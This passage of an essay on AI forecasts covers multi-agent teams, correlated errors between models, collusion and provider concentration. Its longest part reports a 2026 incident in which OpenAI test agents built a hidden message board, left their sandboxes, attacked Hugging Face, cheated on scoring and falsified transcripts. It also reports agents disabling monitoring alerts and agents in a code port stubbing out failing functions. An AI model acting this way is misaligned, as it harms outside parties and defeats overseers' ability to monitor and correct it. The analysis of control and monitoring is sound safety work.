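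It then fell further behind on this measure. On Naam's reading, the original scenario had agents completing tasks that take people months by late 2026. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week. Todd's figure comes from Anthropic's internal capability index, not from tasks of that length, so it could be well off in either direction. Naam puts the shortfall on real work far higher, at more than a hundredfold. That comparison is partly unfair to the forecast, which used METR's scale and said that agents might take much longer to master real tasks.

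*AI 2027* may have been too cautious about the speed of AI research, which matters more to its plot. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders cannot check how firm the estimate is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

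In November 2026, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This implies that he had come to expect it later. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project also shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who also takes the danger seriously, agreed with the direction of the change but still gave less than even odds that an AI able to fully automate AI research would exist in 2027.

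## Do today's agents work as many separate parts or as one system?

A long job can go to several agents. Many of OpenAI's researchers run several at once, and some products divide a job among agents without the user arranging it. Drexler hoped that many AI systems would keep one another in check, so it matters whether a group like this behaves as many systems or as one.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such product. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the model may lose part of a conversation longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Each subagent searches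 the web in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent combines the results and creates more subagents if something is missing. Finally, a citation agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

A single agent failed on the board-member question because it searched one step at a time, which was slow. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But a team typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. So we can't tell from the 90.2% gain how much came from dividing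 the work and how much from using more tokens.

Delegating well was difficult. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The subagents could not coordinate, and the lead agent could not redirect any of them until all had finished. The subagents come close to Drexler's services because their tasks are bounded.

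### When a team beats a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budgets, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams one agent directed the others, in some the agents debated as equals, and some combined both methods. In the simplest teams, the agents worked without communicating and a program combined their answers.

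Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely between benchmarks. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could read a company's official filings while another read the news, and neither had to wait for the other. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. Teams split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the last had any real work to do, and the messages between them used up the budget.

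The paper also reports that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Even the paper's own data fit this rule only roughly. Single agents succeeded on only 34% of a set of command-line tasks, yet adding an orchestrator made the results 19% worse. They succeeded on 63% of a set of office tasks, and debating teams still improved the results by about 6%. If the rule roughly holds, it counts against the services model, because better models will pass 45% on more tasks, and those tasks will then suit one agent better than several. But people also give AI harder jobs as it improves, so teams may still be useful for the largest jobs at any given time. The strongest models tested were GPT-5 and others from 2025.

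The paper reports that teams without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator that checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, so they are not a safety result. The share of tasks that failed rose only by something like 10% to 30%. The teams without contact also didn't vote on or compare answers, so we can learn little from their poor results about what redundancy can do.

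Teams also have a best size, at least for token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that built applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved.

### The Bun port

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents, because few parts of it can be done at the same time. A year later, a much larger team of agents did a coding job that could be divided unusually well. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and many of its crashes came from memory-management mistakes that Rust's compiler would have rejected. Sumner had an interest in making the result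 look good, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to use. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two more looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Other agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors in the same way, then the failing tests. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once.

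According to Bun, the port took 11 days, cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, and passed every existing test, with none skipped or deleted. Users and developers have since found 19 things that worked before but broke in the new version, and the team has fixed them all. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, though nobody can check this. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, checked the claim that Anthropic's Claude Code already runs on the new version and found convincing signs of it in his copy.

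The job was close to ideal for a team because it divided naturally by file, the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks could find many of the differences between the two. This fits what Kim, Gu and colleagues found about finance and Minecraft, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from 64 agents designing a new product.

Even so, the agents interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, several used commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, they replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. In both cases he had the instructions changed and the problem went away. The agents were separate enough to ruin each other's work by accident, but one engineer could correct all of them by editing a few lines of instructions.

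### Barnett and Kokotajlo on copies of GPT-4

Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this kind of arrangement in the 2023 debate over Drexler's report. Barnett credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as one. Kokotajlo thought this was backward. He said that everyone had expected copies, and that the copies of GPT-4 had no factions and were too alike to count as separate AIs. He added that there were three big laboratories with three big models instead of the many separate products Drexler had described.

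Barnett accepted that the copies shared their memories and that GPT-4 wasn't modular. But he pointed out that its values depended partly on its instructions. He also argued that general ability doesn't rule out division of labour, since human assistants are very general and human work is still modular. He wrote that nobody had yet observed groups of GPT-4s coordinating. If a future model took over the world, he expected millions of copies to do it by forming a coalition, and he saw no clear trend towards that.

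Kokotajlo replied that there were no factions only because the models weren't yet doing much as agents. He doubted that different instructions would ever be enough to set copies against each other. He expected a model's goals to come increasingly from its trained parameters, partly because companies were trying to put them there. He said he would change his mind if there were millions of differently trained versions of the largest models, owned by different companies. He didn't expect that to happen and offered to bet.

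That world has not arrived, so Kokotajlo has been right on this point so far. Most of the working agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed used existing models without training them further. In the Bun project, the same model translated, reviewed and repaired the code.

Agents' memory has moved further toward Barnett's view than he claimed at the time. In 2023, a copy of GPT-4 could draw only on its training and the current conversation. Agents now build up their own records as they work, and designers deliberately keep some of those records apart, as Sumner did with his reviewers. But the separation lasts only as long as someone wants to keep it. The Bun port used a guide and a table to give all the agents the same information, and a new model can replace every copy of the old one.

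The evidence on values is harder to interpret. Sumner's reviewers found real faults in the work of other copies, including code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), some agents were instructed to bet against the truth while others on the same model forecast honestly. The two groups' errors had a correlation of −0.33, so when one group was wrong the other tended to be right. Instructions can evidently make copies work against each other, which Kokotajlo had doubted. But all of these copies were following instructions, and in that sense they shared a disposition. These cases don't test his deeper worry, which was about goals that a model would keep whatever its instructions said.

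In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This was the closest case to the coordination that nobody had observed in 2023. Too many agents joined for them to be unrelated services, but it would also be strange for a single entity to attack while 500 or so of its agents took no part.

### Do two checkers miss the same mistakes?

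Another participant in the 2023 debate imagined an AI in control of a country's armed forces staging a coup because of a fault. Using several different AI systems could prevent this, but only if the others didn't share the fault.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The fraction that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

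Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If they fail independently, *ρ* is 0 and both miss the same error 1% of the time. If they always fail on the same errors, *ρ* is 1 and they still miss 10% together, so the second checker adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of errors that get through, from 1% to 1.9%.

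*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would have produced agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models of similar size. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies had built them.

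This makes AI checkers less reliable. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated better models because it marked their correct answers as incorrect on questions it would have got wrong.

Some of the agreement may have harmless causes. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people would pick it too. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem more alike, since faulty questions make up a larger share of the few they still get wrong.

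Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting answers. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated how often two models should pick the same wrong answer to a question from how often the other 36 did. The pairs still failed together more than this predicted. The researchers also wanted to know which pairs were most independent, so they measured how alike two models' writing was by compressing it. If *C* is the size of a text after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

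(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Suppose two texts each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,100 bytes when joined, they share most of their patterns and the distance is 0.1. If they compress to 1,900 bytes, they share few and the distance is 0.9.

After a correction for how often each character occurred, the most distant pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, out of a maximum of 1). The distance was measured on open-ended writing and the errors on separate tests, so the distance seems to capture something general about the models. Differences in the meaning of their answers didn't predict anything useful on their own. A company that picks a second model because its answers read differently may therefore get less independence than it expects. The overall association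 between distance and shared errors was modest, though, and on six of the ten benchmarks it could have been zero.

Copies of one model are worse still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the errors of agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters. For *n* agents it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

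By this formula, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so with this correlation even a thousand agents would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one agent achieved alone.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining programs by majority vote makes them more reliable, using solutions that twelve models wrote to 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible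 gain. Changing the programming language or the style of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

People don't fail independently either. Nogueira and colleagues built on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers working separately wrote versions of the same program. Their programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had misread the specification in the same way. So a team of models should be compared with a team of people who have somewhat similar educations. The scale may be different with AI, because a single model can write code for far more companies at once than any human programmer can.

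It's unclear how far these results apply to reviewers like Sumner's. The studies of questions and code compared models doing the same task, whereas his reviewers had to find faults in finished work. That may be easier, and a reviewer may well catch a mistake it would have made itself. Most of the 19 faults that his reviewers missed came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes one kind of check from the released version of a program, along with any useful work written inside it. Several copies of one model could plausibly all miss this, but the test suite didn't catch it either, and human reviewers might also have missed it. Repeating part of the port with another company's model as the reviewer would help settle the question.

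Using a second company's model is only a partial remedy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test against the same benchmarks, so different brand names are weak evidence of independence. Different models will also judge a program against the same specification, so if it is wrong, they can all approve the wrong program. The paper does mention a more encouraging case, in which voting among three agent-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

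### Can copies collude?

Two agents can fail together without any contact, but to collude they have to cooperate. Drexler thought builders could prevent collusion by using diverse systems that share little information and don't remember past dealings. Many commercial uses of agents don't meet those conditions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went.

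These agents could see earlier prices, so each could respond to what the other had done. Drexler's safeguards would have removed that history, so the experiment doesn't show that they fail. It does show a drawback of using them, because a business needs to know what its competitors have been charging to set its own prices. A company that wants its agents to learn from experience has a similar reason to give them memory.

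A participant in the 2023 debate suggested applying something close to Drexler's design to language models. Each session would start afresh, models would pass each other only short, readable messages, and a model from another company would check the results. He had noticed that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking output when a new session examined it without the original prompt. Sumner's reviewers rely on much the same effect. The participant also saw two ways information could get around these limits. Models trained on one another's writing might pick up a private code, and a model that can browse the web might read notes that another copy left there. The second problem is now more pressing, because today's agents often have web access and shared files, which their work requires.

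### General intelligence as a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived part of Drexler's idea. They argue that safety researchers have assumed AGI will be a single system and have neglected the possibility of "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a group of coordinating agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI alone. They think people should prepare for this possibility, though they don't claim it is certain.

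Drexler offered such a collection as a safer alternative to a dangerous agent, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues worry that a group could be dangerous even if each member had passed its safety tests, because the tests cover one agent at a time. They propose that agents do business with each other inside controlled markets that are partly or completely closed off from the real economy. The markets would have rules for transactions, records that auditors can inspect, reputations for the agents, and human oversight.

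The finance results from Kim, Gu and colleagues give the hypothesis some support, since the team had no larger budget than the single agent it beat. A group can clearly do some jobs that its members do badly alone. But the same study found that teams did no better than single agents on average, and that they had less room to gain as their members improved. If single models keep getting better quickly, one of them may reach general ability before any network of weaker ones does.

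A patchwork also needs parts with different skills. Adding another copy of Claude to the Bun port made the work faster but added no new abilities. The chemistry agents that Pan and colleagues found are a better example of what the DeepMind researchers have in mind, because they combine a general model with specialised scientific ones. Such agents are much less common than teams built on general models alone.

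The proposed markets would suffer from the same lack of variety. A market price is informative when traders know different things and make different mistakes. The ten copies didn't, so their market did no better than one agent. Reputations would also be less reliable, because a thousand agents running on one model can all earn spotless records until a situation arises that they all handle badly. Audits depend less on variety among the agents, as long as the auditor doesn't run on the same model.

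## Have agents stayed within the limits set for them?

Drexler's services picture and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology picture both depend on AI systems staying within limits. Drexler expected the task itself to limit a system, by giving it one result to deliver and no reason to do anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits that people impose from outside. In 2026 agents at several leading companies got past limits of both kinds. The most serious well-documented case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

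### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on it. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to find out what they were capable of.

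Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that some agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software system. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

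If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them attacked. That figure makes the models look better behaved than they were, because it includes agents that never found the message board and so had no chance to refuse. Of 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

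Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not raise their scores.

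The agents also adopted one another's goals. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task, but carried on. They coordinated poorly, getting in each other's way and sometimes ignoring requests to pause.

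A fixed task with a clear end therefore did not keep these agents within bounds. Drexler's view can be partly defended. A service should be able to report that it has found no solution and stop, but OpenAI says these agents rarely gave up and that training had reinforced some of their more elaborate cheating. Drexler also recommended using different systems, whereas these were copies of a few models from one company. But he recommended keeping systems apart too, and OpenAI had tried to do that. In his argument about collusion, he assumes that the builder decides which systems can communicate, and these agents changed that arrangement themselves.

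### Two months of warnings

An agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. Later that month a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the messages were. Their repairs erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

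Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected those agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

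*Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that programs monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI wasn't running those monitors on these tests. Hindsight may have influenced the estimate, because the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind when it reviewed the records. If the estimate is right, though, OpenAI wasn't using the best available control, so the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI used its controls than of how well they work.

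The agents' interest in tampering with their own records is more worrying for monitoring as a method. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in altering the transcripts of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. A monitor could still have caught them by reading that reasoning, but this works only as long as models keep writing down what they are about to do.

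The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. So the attack did limited harm, but the agents had enough access to do more. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which suggests that the harm was limited partly because the agents happened to have a different aim.

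### Tests and everyday work

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own models for similar behaviour. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that the company found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Anthropic said these had happened in misconfigured tests. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, describes the Google case as another escape from a test environment.

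OpenAI has described a simpler failure at Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities. A configuration mistake gave a model internet access, and the model got into a real website through what seems to have been a basic weakness. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's data. It also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment. Because one mistake can lead to disclosures by several companies, the number of disclosures can overstate the number of independent failures of control.

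Other cases affected people who were not involved in testing AI. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a website anyone can edit, where they traded tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several websites. The company wrote in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact" in 2026.

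In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. That case became known for the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count also comes without a total number of runs. A single test in July involved tens of thousands of agents, so 80 could be a tiny share of all runs, but one incident can involve hundreds of agents.

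The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. Such a rate is far too high for an agent with access to a bank's systems, but the rate in everyday work may be different.

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. It found that the most common kinds of misbehaviour, including getting around restrictions and deceiving people, each affected less than 1% of traffic, and it found no scheming or sabotage in real use. The results are reassuring, although 1% of ten million runs would still be 100,000.

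The disclosures in October were less reassuring. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts while doing two coding tasks. OpenAI listed no outside party as affected and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. These cases did less harm than the July attack, but in one way they are stronger evidence against control, because the agents interfered with their monitor while doing ordinary work.

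### What companies and governments did

OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs, began building more isolated test environments and assigned more computing power to monitoring. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation, cites a source as saying the company moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The investigation also found that employees had raised security concerns for years, including with executives and the board.

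These measures didn't end the problem. In September an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is costly, so this is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously. It is also evidence that the problem remained in a newer model. Inc. Russia reported in November that the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was uncertain too, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

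Outsiders learned much of this because OpenAI chose to tell them. Platformer notes that the company had no duty to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports. In November, it gave four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is much better access than outsiders had before, but Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

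Governments have more power to compel companies. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, though the court might count violations quite differently. According to Cross, OpenAI was already spending $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' activity, so an order to change its practices would probably matter more than the fine.

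OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the claims by late November. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry.

Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* reports that Arizona's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents broke into banks' networks. At the time of the report, she had named no banks and filed no charges. If agents in commercial use did this, serious breaches are not limited to risky tests.

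### A careless company or a failure of control?

The essayist Rao describes two extreme views of the July attack. Some see an early outbreak of machine civilisation, and others see an ordinary security failure caused by poor isolation and an irresponsible test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, leans towards the second view. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

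Bonta's argument suits the normal-technology thesis. A state is using existing laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices against a company it considers careless, as it might after a chemical leak. Hugging Face contained the damage, and OpenAI delayed work it wanted to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes a similar comparison in its title. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever their operators do. But Perrow thought this was a reason to abandon nuclear power, so an accident can be "normal" in his sense without being acceptable.

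Narayanan and Kapoor had already published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May. Its subtitle, "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance", fits their preference for building up ordinary institutions over emergency measures. The list of important essays on their website still had nothing specifically about the incidents in early September.

The attack does contradict their claim, as they worded it, that risks arise in deployment and not in development. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes from that claim that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities advance. But OpenAI was still testing the unreleased model that did most of the damage in July, and Hugging Face had not adopted it or agreed to the risk. The two authors could reply that running an agent in a test already counts as deployment. That would make their wording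 consistent with the attack, but much of their optimism rests on the time customers, professions and regulators take to let a product into use, and none of them had any say here.

Fowler compares the breaches to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which seems a better analogy than a faulty product. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have preferred to compare AI safety to seat belts and traffic laws. Those protect people on the road, but a car doesn't leave the factory by itself. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow strict rules before anyone makes a product, and companies that test dangerous agents may need to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without giving up the rest of their view, since such rules would also be limits imposed from outside.

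It is still unclear whether control can work without alignment. The July attack was a poor test because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and wasn't running the monitors that might have raised the alarm. But a safety method also depends on the people who use it. OpenAI knew it was testing models for dangerous abilities, had seen warnings for weeks and still left important controls off. If a leading company does this under competitive pressure, less careful ones probably will too. OpenAI now says it needs both alignment and control.

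A direct test would repeat the July evaluation inside a sealed copy of the systems involved, with the monitors on and security staff ready to respond. If the monitors stopped the agents early in nearly every trial, the case for control would be much stronger. If the agents disabled the monitors or learned to hide their reasoning from them, better management wouldn't be enough.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If OpenAI can remove the behaviour by correcting a few rewards and giving agents an acceptable way to give up, this will look like an ordinary engineering fault. If the behaviour keeps returning in more capable models despite such corrections, the companies will also have to solve alignment.

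The most useful evidence about everyday use would be the rate of serious breaches among agents with normal safeguards. If *n* independent runs produce no breach, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So a company would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that breaches happen in fewer than one run in 10,000. It would need many more if the agents were copies that could communicate, because their runs wouldn't be independent. A yearly count of incidents isn't a good substitute. Companies have only recently begun to look for incidents carefully, so a rising count could mean that they are getting better at finding them.

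## Has AI come to depend on a few model providers?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a few models from a single company. Many businesses run agents on models from that company or a few rivals, so one flaw or decision at a provider can affect many products at once. Matthew Barnett predicted this kind of dependence in 2023, in his critique of Drexler's report. He wrote that only a few firms could supply the best foundation models, because training one costs so much. In his view, a firm using a hundredth as much computing as the leader would have effectively no market share.

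### Why so few companies train the best models

A provider pays for training once, however many customers it has, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. If training costs *F*, each million tokens costs *c* to produce, and the provider sells *q* million tokens, the average cost per million is

*c* + *F*/*q*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is $10 billion, *c* is $1 and *q* is 10 billion. The average cost is then $2. A rival that trains an equally good model but sells a tenth as much has an average cost of $11. It has to charge more, lose money or train a cheaper model.

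Training GPT-4 took about $78 million of computing and training Gemini Ultra took an estimated $191 million, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital investor. Newcomers now face much larger bills. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source AI, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing through 2029. Each monthly payment is nearly twice the cost of the computing used to train GPT-4, though Reflection may not use all the computing it buys for training.

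Providers also need advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur say the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. (Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow at Princeton, is not related to Sayash Kapoor.) Production of these chips is therefore more concentrated than the supply of models, and a halt at TSMC would hurt all the leading providers at once.

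Computing capacity has more owners, but some of them rent it to their competitors. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models, receives $920 million a month from Google and about $1.25 billion from Anthropic, according to Park (2026). Renting can help competition because it lets Reflection use capacity it could not afford to build. But a company that rents could lose access if the owner wants the chips for its own models. After the first three months, either side can end Reflection's contract with 90 days' notice.

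### Does a hundredth of the computing mean no customers?

Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train models allow a rough test of Barnett's threshold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5.0 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, which a Chinese company released about five months later, in December, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, or 119 times fewer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, Grok 4 scored 147.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

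This comparison favors DeepSeek more than Barnett's wording requires. Grok 4 probably used the most computing at the time, but it never led the index. GPT-5, which did, came out a month later and scored 150, but Epoch's estimate of its computing is only 16 times DeepSeek's figure. Epoch calls its estimates for both American models speculative. DeepSeek also had five more months to learn from other people's research, so a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing would probably be further behind if the two were compared on the same day.

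Such a company could still find customers. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1/86 of the computing used for Grok 4. The makers of Cursor, a popular coding tool, built their own model, Composer 2, on it, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Barnett was right that few firms would reach the frontier, but he seems to have underestimated the demand for models some way behind it.

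### Who holds the lead

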